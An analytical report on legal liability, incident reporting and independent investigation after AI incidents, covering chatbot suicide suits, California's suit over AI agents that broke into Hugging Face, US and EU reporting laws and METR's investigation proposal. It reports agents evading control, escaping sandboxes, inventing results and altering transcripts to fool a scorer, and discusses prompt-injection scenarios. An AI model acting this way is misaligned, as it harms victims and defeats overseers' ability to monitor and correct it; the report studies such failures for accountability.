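Under the last presumption, the family has to show that a defect is likely before the court will presume one. How much this helps depends on the country's usual standard of proof. German courts normally require a judge to be fully convinced of a fact, so having to show only that a defect is likely makes the family's task much easier. Irish courts already require only that a fact be more likely than not, so the presumption could help little there.

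### Garcia, Raine and the chatbot as a product

American courts have no equivalent rule that software is a product. Feldman says the underlying question is whether AI models are more like libraries or active advisers. Courts have usually refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product, even when following the book's advice harmed a reader.

The best-known ruling on chatbots came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in its conversations. The judge also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected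 speech.

The court assumed that the claimant's allegations were true, as courts do when deciding whether to dismiss a claim. It did not find that the app was defective or had caused the death. The parties, including co-defendant Google, agreed to settle in January 2026. No appeal court reviewed the ruling, and other courts do not have to follow it.

The judge's distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check but harder to apply to a harmful answer, because a language model's design consists largely of what makes some answers more likely than others. Claimants therefore have a reason to base their cases on missing safeguards, which they can prove from the app's settings and design documents, and to use transcripts mainly to show what followed.

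*Raine v. OpenAI* tests the misuse defence. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. In its response that November, OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that he had misused the product. It pointed out that its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited bypassing ChatGPT's safeguards or using it for self-harm. It also argued that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

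A user's breach of the terms is weak evidence that the use was unforeseeable, because a company that forbids minors from using its product without permission, or forbids discussions of self-harm, has probably thought of both. The terms could still matter in deciding whether OpenAI gave adequate warnings or how much responsibility a user bears. The 100 referrals are better evidence for OpenAI, but a jury would need the full conversations to judge them, because a chatbot could give a helpline number many times and still undermine that advice in between.

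European law would give the terms less weight. Under the directive, a contract cannot limit a maker's liability to an injured person. The maker could still argue that the user was at fault, but showing that the user ignored a clause would not be enough.

KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes families in San Francisco who are still finding out whether they can hold OpenAI legally responsible. States have also started suing. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), Florida's June 2026 complaint includes claims of strict liability, negligence, misrepresentation and public nuisance.

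### California's suit over the Hugging Face intrusion

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July intrusion at Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that many people share. Unlike Florida, California did not plead product liability.

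These theories probably fit the incident better. Most of the agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had not released, and Hugging Face was not a customer injured by something it had bought. California can also ask a court to change OpenAI's practices without proving that any product was defective.

The complaint accepts that no one ordered the agents to attack Hugging Face but denies that they simply went rogue. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls, and that it missed or ignored signs of trouble in the preceding weeks.

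Outside investigators and OpenAI have confirmed some of the underlying facts, including that OpenAI's usual safeguards were removed for the test. The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack or whether its promises were misleading. The complaint also simplifies at least one point. It states that OpenAI claimed to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company's own monitoring had flagged the agents first.

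Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports another allegation, that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. If true, this would support the claim that OpenAI misled people and make it harder to call the next incident unforeseeable. However, the number alone does not show how serious the losses of control were or how many happened before July.

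California wants court orders, the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. The maximum would be $400,000 for 80 incidents, or $5 billion if the court counted one misleading statement to each of a million customers.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit appears to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

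The comparison with other labs helps OpenAI only a little. Common practice in an industry is some evidence of reasonable care, but a problem that every lab already knew about would also be foreseeable. If the other labs identified it only after July, the comparison is weaker evidence of foreseeability. Either way, it does not answer the claim about misleading promises, which depends on what OpenAI said and did. California's nuisance claim looks more vulnerable, since the known victims are particular organisations rather than the general public. The state argues that any computer connected to the internet is at risk, but a court may find this too speculative.

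Private groups have brought related cases. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes an earlier suit by a legal nonprofit. In November, four other nonprofits jointly sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges, among other things, that autonomous agents submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts.

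### When the defendant holds the logs

Even a state government can struggle to get an AI company's records. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Before the court can decide whether the attack was foreseeable, it may have to decide what OpenAI must hand over.

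The table compares who normally has to prove each point. American rules vary between states.

| Point in dispute | Negligence | American strict liability | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker was careless | Claimant | Irrelevant in principle | Irrelevant |
| The product was defective | Not required, but useful evidence | Claimant, though in California the maker may have to justify its design | Claimant, unless the court presumes it |
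| The defect or carelessness caused the harm | Claimant | Claimant | Claimant, unless the court presumes it |
| Nobody could have discovered the defect | Part of the argument about care | Varies | Maker |

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial. If a company had a duty to preserve electronic records and destroyed them to keep them from its opponent, a federal court can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company. But the duty begins only when the company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, so routine deletion before then usually carries no penalty.

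The directive has a similar gap, because a company has to disclose only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If its system automatically deleted the heating agent's logs after 30 days, the company may have nothing to disclose, and the family might not benefit from the presumption against companies that withhold evidence. The family has three years to sue after it learns, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would not cover that period either.

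The family would then have to rely on the presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove. A court should treat the missing logs as one of those difficulties, since otherwise a company could improve its legal position by keeping fewer records. But the directive does not expressly require courts to do this, so anyone harmed by an AI system should ask the company in writing to preserve its records as soon as possible.

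### Dividing the cost

If the maker has to pay whether or not it was careless, the family does not always need to establish why the agent turned off the heating, because the same defect can support a claim under two different causes. Suppose the defect is that the agent can turn off the heating in a frost without anyone's confirmation. The family can show that a confirmation step would have prevented the flood whether the agent misread the forecast or followed an outsider's hidden instruction. It does not need to prove which happened, much as the insurers in the Nord Stream case did not need to identify the saboteur.

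That approach fails if someone in the household wanted the heating off. Under strict liability, the family does not have to prove fault, but it still has to prove that the defect caused the damage.

| Source of the order | Would a confirmation step have prevented the flood? | Likely result under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the forecast | Yes, if it had asked the family | The seller pays €30,000 |
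| The family's teenage son gave it out of spite | No, because he would have confirmed it | The claim probably fails |
| An outsider hid it in a calendar invitation | Yes, if it had asked the family | The seller pays €30,000 |

If the son's order succeeded partly because of some other defect, the court could still reduce the compensation, because the directive allows this when someone the victim is responsible for was also at fault.

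Once the family has been paid, the cause of the incident determines who bears the cost. Suppose a court assigns 50% of the responsibility for the attack to the outsider, 30% to the seller of the heating agent and 20% to the developer of its model. The directive lets the family recover the full €30,000 from either company, provided that both are liable, even if nobody can find the outsider. If each company owed only its own share, the family would receive €15,000 from the two of them. If national law then divides the outsider's share between the companies in proportion to their own, the seller pays €18,000 in total and the developer €12,000.

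To recover that €12,000, the seller would probably have to show that the model itself was defective, not just that the seller's software had given it too much control. The developer holds most of the evidence about the model. The directive's disclosure rules are written for people seeking compensation for damage, so a seller suing its supplier may have to rely on national law and its contract. An insurer that has paid the family is better placed, because it can take over the family's claim.

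The seller may also have waived its right to recover money from the software's developer. The directive allows such a waiver when a company builds software made by a small enterprise into its product. The seller would then have to bear the full €30,000 unless somebody caught the attacker.

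## Reporting duties and who investigates

The cause of an AI incident affects who needs to be told about it as well as who pays. After an attack, the police and the national cybersecurity agency can look for the intruder and warn other targets. Police also deal with criminal misuse, though the developer can usually act first by closing the account. If an AI system in a medical device or a power network malfunctions, the regulator for that product may be able to order a repair or a recall. Misalignment mainly concerns the developer's safety team, which can retrain the model or withdraw it.

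A company often has to choose whom to tell before it knows the cause. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised its own models were behind the July 2026 intrusion, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Contacting the FBI was sensible for the victim of an apparent crime, but the people who could stop the agents worked at OpenAI.

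Even a company that knows the cause of an incident may be slow to report it. OpenAI learned in August that its agents had breached the Australian government portal. Australia's prime minister said the company did not notify him until 10 September, when it sent its findings to a general government inbox (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*).

### What the reporting laws cover

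Four sets of rules deal specifically with serious AI incidents. The table gives their position in December 2026.

| Rules | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
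| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models that have signed the code, to the European Commission's AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | In use; signing is voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
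| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, to a new state office called DIGIT | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk start on the same delayed dates as the logging duties. The code has more effect today. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents whether or not they sign the code, and following the code is one way to meet that duty.

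Under the European rules, the duty to report depends on whether the AI system contributed to the harm, not why. Article 73 requires a provider to report once it establishes a causal link, direct or indirect, between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. For a death, a suspected link is enough. The deadlines in the table are maximums, counted from when the provider learns of the incident. The provider can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

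The code's deadlines start when a developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The report covers the chain of events and the root cause, including the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. This order is sensible because the authority hears about the harm within days and the developer has time to explain it.

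California and New York instead define a "critical safety incident", and their definitions partly depend on the cause. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California's law lists four kinds of incident, and New York's closely follows it:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises. This means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident in which the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
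3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first is an attack. The second can include misuse, such as a terrorist getting help with a bioweapon. The third is usually a malfunction, and the fourth is misalignment.

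Both laws set high thresholds for reporting. The PocketOS deletion would not have been reportable under either, because nobody was hurt and the loss was far below $1 billion. The Hugging Face intrusion might not have been reportable either. It would most plausibly qualify under the fourth kind, since some agents altered their own transcripts to deceive an automatic scorer. OpenAI could argue that the scorer was not one of its safety controls, or that the tampering did not raise the risk of a catastrophe. If it is unclear whether a law covers the best-known AI incident of the year, that law probably misses many smaller warning signs.

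The public will see little of what companies do report. *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) explains that New York's reports are exempt from the state's public records law. California has a similar exemption. Secrecy may encourage frank reports and keep attackers from learning about unfixed flaws, but it also means a victim cannot use the report to find out which model caused the harm.

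New York's attorney general enforces the RAISE Act and announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a similar law in Illinois starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws, all of which include incident reporting.

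### One death and six reports

Suppose that in January 2028 an AI agent running part of a European city's electricity network cuts the power for six hours, and a patient dies when a ventilator stops. A software company sells the agent, which runs on a frontier model from an American developer that has signed the EU code. The log shows that the agent sent the command with its own credential, but not whether an engineer told it to, an outsider planted the instruction, or the agent decided on its own.

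For simplicity, we assume that all three companies learn of the death and the agent's role on the first day, and that the American laws apply to incidents abroad. The electricity company also has duties under NIS2, the EU's directive on the cybersecurity of essential services.

| Due within | Report | Does the duty depend on why the agent acted? |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Electricity company's early warning to the national cybersecurity authority | No, but it must mention any suspicion of a malicious act |
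| 72 hours | Electricity company's fuller notification | No |
| 72 hours | Model developer's report to New York | Yes |
| 10 days | Software company's report under Article 73 | No, a suspected link to the death is enough |
| 10 days | Model developer's report under the EU code | No |
| 15 days | Model developer's report to California | Yes |

The two-day limit for infrastructure probably does not apply, because the power came back and the disruption was therefore not irreversible.

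On day 20, investigators find that a contractor's maintenance file contained a hidden instruction to cut the power. The cause was an attack, but every deadline in the table has passed. The companies still had to file the European reports on time, and they can correct them. The American duties are less clear, because California's law does not define "loss of control". If an engineer had told the agent to cut the power out of spite, the developer would not have lost control of its model and would have had nothing to report. If the agent had acted by itself, the developer probably would have had to report. A prompt injection falls between these two cases, because the agent followed an instruction from someone who had no right to give it one.

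California's 15-day deadline also starts when the developer discovers the critical safety incident. A developer that has not ruled out the spiteful engineer as the cause could say that it has not yet discovered such an incident. Reporting as soon as a loss of control is a reasonable possibility would be safer. Some of those reports would be unnecessary, but waiting would leave other cities running the same agent for three weeks without warning.

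Article 73 also requires the software company to inform the authorities before it alters the agent in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. The electricity company will want a repair that night, so somebody should first take a snapshot of the agent and its files. If a technician reinstalled the agent and cleared its files, the contractor's file might never be found.

### What US agencies advise

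NIST plans to handle attacks separately from other incidents. Raunak and Cihon describe two workstreams. The first will update existing cybersecurity practices to cover attacks on AI systems. The second will produce recommendations for misuse and malfunction, particularly where they harm national security or public safety. The split makes sense for specialists who already know the cause. A response team that does not know the cause would have to start with both sets of guidance, so it would help if both sets began with the same steps: stop the agent, revoke its credentials and copy the records.

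In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which gives guidance on agents that act without authorisation. It lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The guidance refers to AI as "super intelligence" (SI), which is now the federal government's preferred term.

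The guidance defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that breach limits set by their operator. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. According to a footnote, actions caused by a prompt injection or a planted backdoor count as instructed. The definition therefore excludes misuse and attacks. It covers both mistakes and misalignment because it does not depend on what the agent knew. This helps in the first hours after an incident because a company can respond without deciding what its model believed. Anthropic got that question wrong the first time it reviewed its own models' break-ins.

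The fifth practice is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. Going by the definition, that evidence has to establish who or what directed the action, which limits it breached and how much harm it did. As in Alibaba's case, investigators would need the rest of the agent's context as well as a list of its commands.

Some of the preventive measures should make this easier. Written task limits give investigators something to compare the agent's actions with, and routing network traffic through a monitored gateway creates a record that the agent may be unable to alter. But the agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, and discarding a server after each test destroys its logs unless somebody has copied them elsewhere.

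Other recommended practices include verifying containment before agents resume work, coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. OpenAI might have handled its July restart differently under this guidance. It had approved new runs two days after staff found that agents had taken over an internal server. The agencies also want senior executives to take part in such decisions after being briefed on the risks (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

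The same article reports that the guidance warns against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that companies now do almost exactly that because there is too much data for people to read. Both points are right, so people should choose for themselves which sample to check instead of reading only what the monitor has flagged.

### The victim's position

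Parnes (2026) criticises the guidance for leaving victims "dangerously exposed" in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* The criticism is largely fair. A company in Hugging Face's position cannot tell from its own logs whether the intruder is a criminal or an AI agent that has escaped a test. The October practices are voluntary, so the company cannot demand a call or a transcript from the organisation that runs the agents.

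The guidance recommends that organisations create a channel for affected outsiders to report incidents, and it includes coordinating with affected parties among the ten practices. Such a channel could have reduced the days Hugging Face and OpenAI spent investigating the same intrusion separately, but only if Hugging Face had known which company to contact.

*CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA has since issued defensive guidance for government agencies and critical infrastructure facing AI-driven attacks. A victim can contain an intrusion without knowing who is behind it, but still needs the developer to find out whether the agents kept copies of the victim's data.

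### METR's proposal for independent investigations

In July 2026 METR proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them. METR had documented 44 incidents in a report that May, including sandbox escapes, invented results and attempts by agents to hide what they had done.

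As The Decoder describes the proposal, an investigation would have two parts. The first would establish what happened: which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed, whether they deceived anyone or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second would examine where the behaviour came from: whether particular training runs had reinforced it, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause.

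Answering these questions takes much more than logs. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for comparable incidents. For the most thorough inquiries, it also suggests ablation tests, in which the developer removes part of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that investigators could first do a narrower one and publish the basic facts. In the Hugging Face case, METR got six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model.

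The emphasis on motives is justified. If agents broke into Hugging Face because their task was impossible, better tasks might prevent another break-in. If training taught them to satisfy a scorer by any means, the next model might do the same even on a task it can solve. But even investigators with good access may not be able to determine the motive, as the replays of Mythos 5's attack showed.

Critics also ask why developers rely on small nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research instead of established incident-response firms. Those firms know how to secure servers and trace intruders, but they have less experience judging whether a chain of thought reliably explains why a model acted as it did. A serious case requires both skills, and the objection would carry less weight if the developer did not choose the investigators.

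### The comparison with air accidents

Aviation has a long-established system of independent investigation. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, an investigation's only purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation, and the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built can send representatives. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) lets the manufacturer and the airline contribute technical experts, but it excludes their lawyers and insurers and writes the conclusions itself.

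In aviation, the suspected cause can determine which agency leads the investigation. If the US attorney general finds that a crash may have been an intentional crime, the NTSB must hand priority to the FBI. After TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in July 1996, killing 230 people, the two agencies investigated side by side. The FBI spent 16 months investigating whether a bomb or missile was responsible and found no evidence of a crime. In 2000 the NTSB concluded that a fuel tank had exploded, probably because of an electrical fault. An AI incident that could be either an attack or a malfunction also needs parallel investigations, with both teams working from the same copies of the evidence.

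AI investigators would have one advantage over air crash investigators, because they can run a model thousands of times, while nobody can put a pilot through the same flight again. In other respects they would be worse off. The law requires airliners to carry crash-resistant recorders, and the NTSB can take charge of the wreckage. After an AI incident, the developer usually keeps the weights and transcripts and decides who sees them.

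Congress is considering ways to change that. A September 2026 bill from Senator Ed Markey would create a five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations with its own technical staff and the power to subpoena witnesses. The board could examine near misses as well as completed attacks. However, Johnson reports that its reviews of agent-led hacks would cover those affecting federal information systems or critical infrastructure, so a break-in at a private company like Hugging Face might not qualify. In November, lawmakers from both parties proposed their own cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

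### Keeping safety findings out of court

Markey's board would work "without assigning legal fault or liability", but a claimant's lawyer could still read its findings to a jury. The NTSB has stronger protection because American law bars the use of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages, although claimants can still use its investigators' factual reports.

The argument for stronger protection is that people talk more freely when their words cannot be used against their employer in a lawsuit. An engineer might admit that they saw the agents' message board in May and ignored it. Companies might also invite investigators in more readily, which matters while investigations remain voluntary.

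There are good reasons not to copy the rule in full. Victims of AI incidents already struggle to get evidence, and California says that even its subpoenas to OpenAI produced little. If the only people with access to the transcripts wrote a report that no court could use, each claimant would have to investigate again, probably with less access. A developer could also try to keep embarrassing documents out of court by handing them to the investigators. Airlines and manufacturers answer to a regulator that can ground aircraft, whether or not anyone sues. AI developers face much less supervision of that kind, so lawsuits matter more for making them careful.

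The argument about frankness also applies only to people. A model does not write a less candid chain of thought because a court may read the transcript. A reasonable compromise would protect staff interviews and the investigators' opinions, but leave logs, transcripts and documents that existed before the investigation open to the courts. A developer might respond by keeping fewer logs, so the compromise would also need a duty to retain them.

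### Blaming a state for what an AI did

The most dangerous mistake may be to conclude wrongly that another government ordered the attack. RAND explored this in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which it ran four times with different participants. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the two-hour sessions, in each of which ten to 16 people played senior US officials advising the president. They first faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were still spreading.

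Participants favoured "mutually incompatible" responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent, so they wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly. They noted that much of the expertise was in private AI companies and much of the evidence was in privately owned networks. Many thought that the United States lacked the means to respond to such an attack and needed to prepare backup systems and a plan.

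Four sessions with selected participants cannot show what a real government would do. They also do not measure how often officials would blame the wrong party, because the organisers revealed the answer in the second round. The exercise does show why acting on a provisional answer is risky. If officials retaliated against China in the first week, they could not undo it in the second and might lose the help of a country that also needed to shut the agents down.

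A government can wait much longer for an answer than the week in RAND's fictional scenario. Australia waited twelve weeks, and the agents in that case belonged to a company in a friendly country. Officials might have read the same traffic very differently if it had come from a rival's servers during a crisis. International law gives governments a reason to wait, since a state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country can be responsible for the harm.

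Tracing an attack to a model does not show that a government was responsible for it. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which senior officials had to respond to criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for cyberattacks. A victim abroad could correctly trace those attacks to FlowGPT but wrongly blame the government that backed it.

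An attack could also be mistaken for a malfunction, because a state that had ordered one could claim that its agents had escaped. To check that claim, the victim's investigators would need to see the agents' instructions and transcripts. In aviation, Annex 13 lets the country that built a crashed aircraft take part in an investigation abroad. A treaty on AI incidents could also give access in the other direction, by letting the country that suffered the damage send investigators to the developer.
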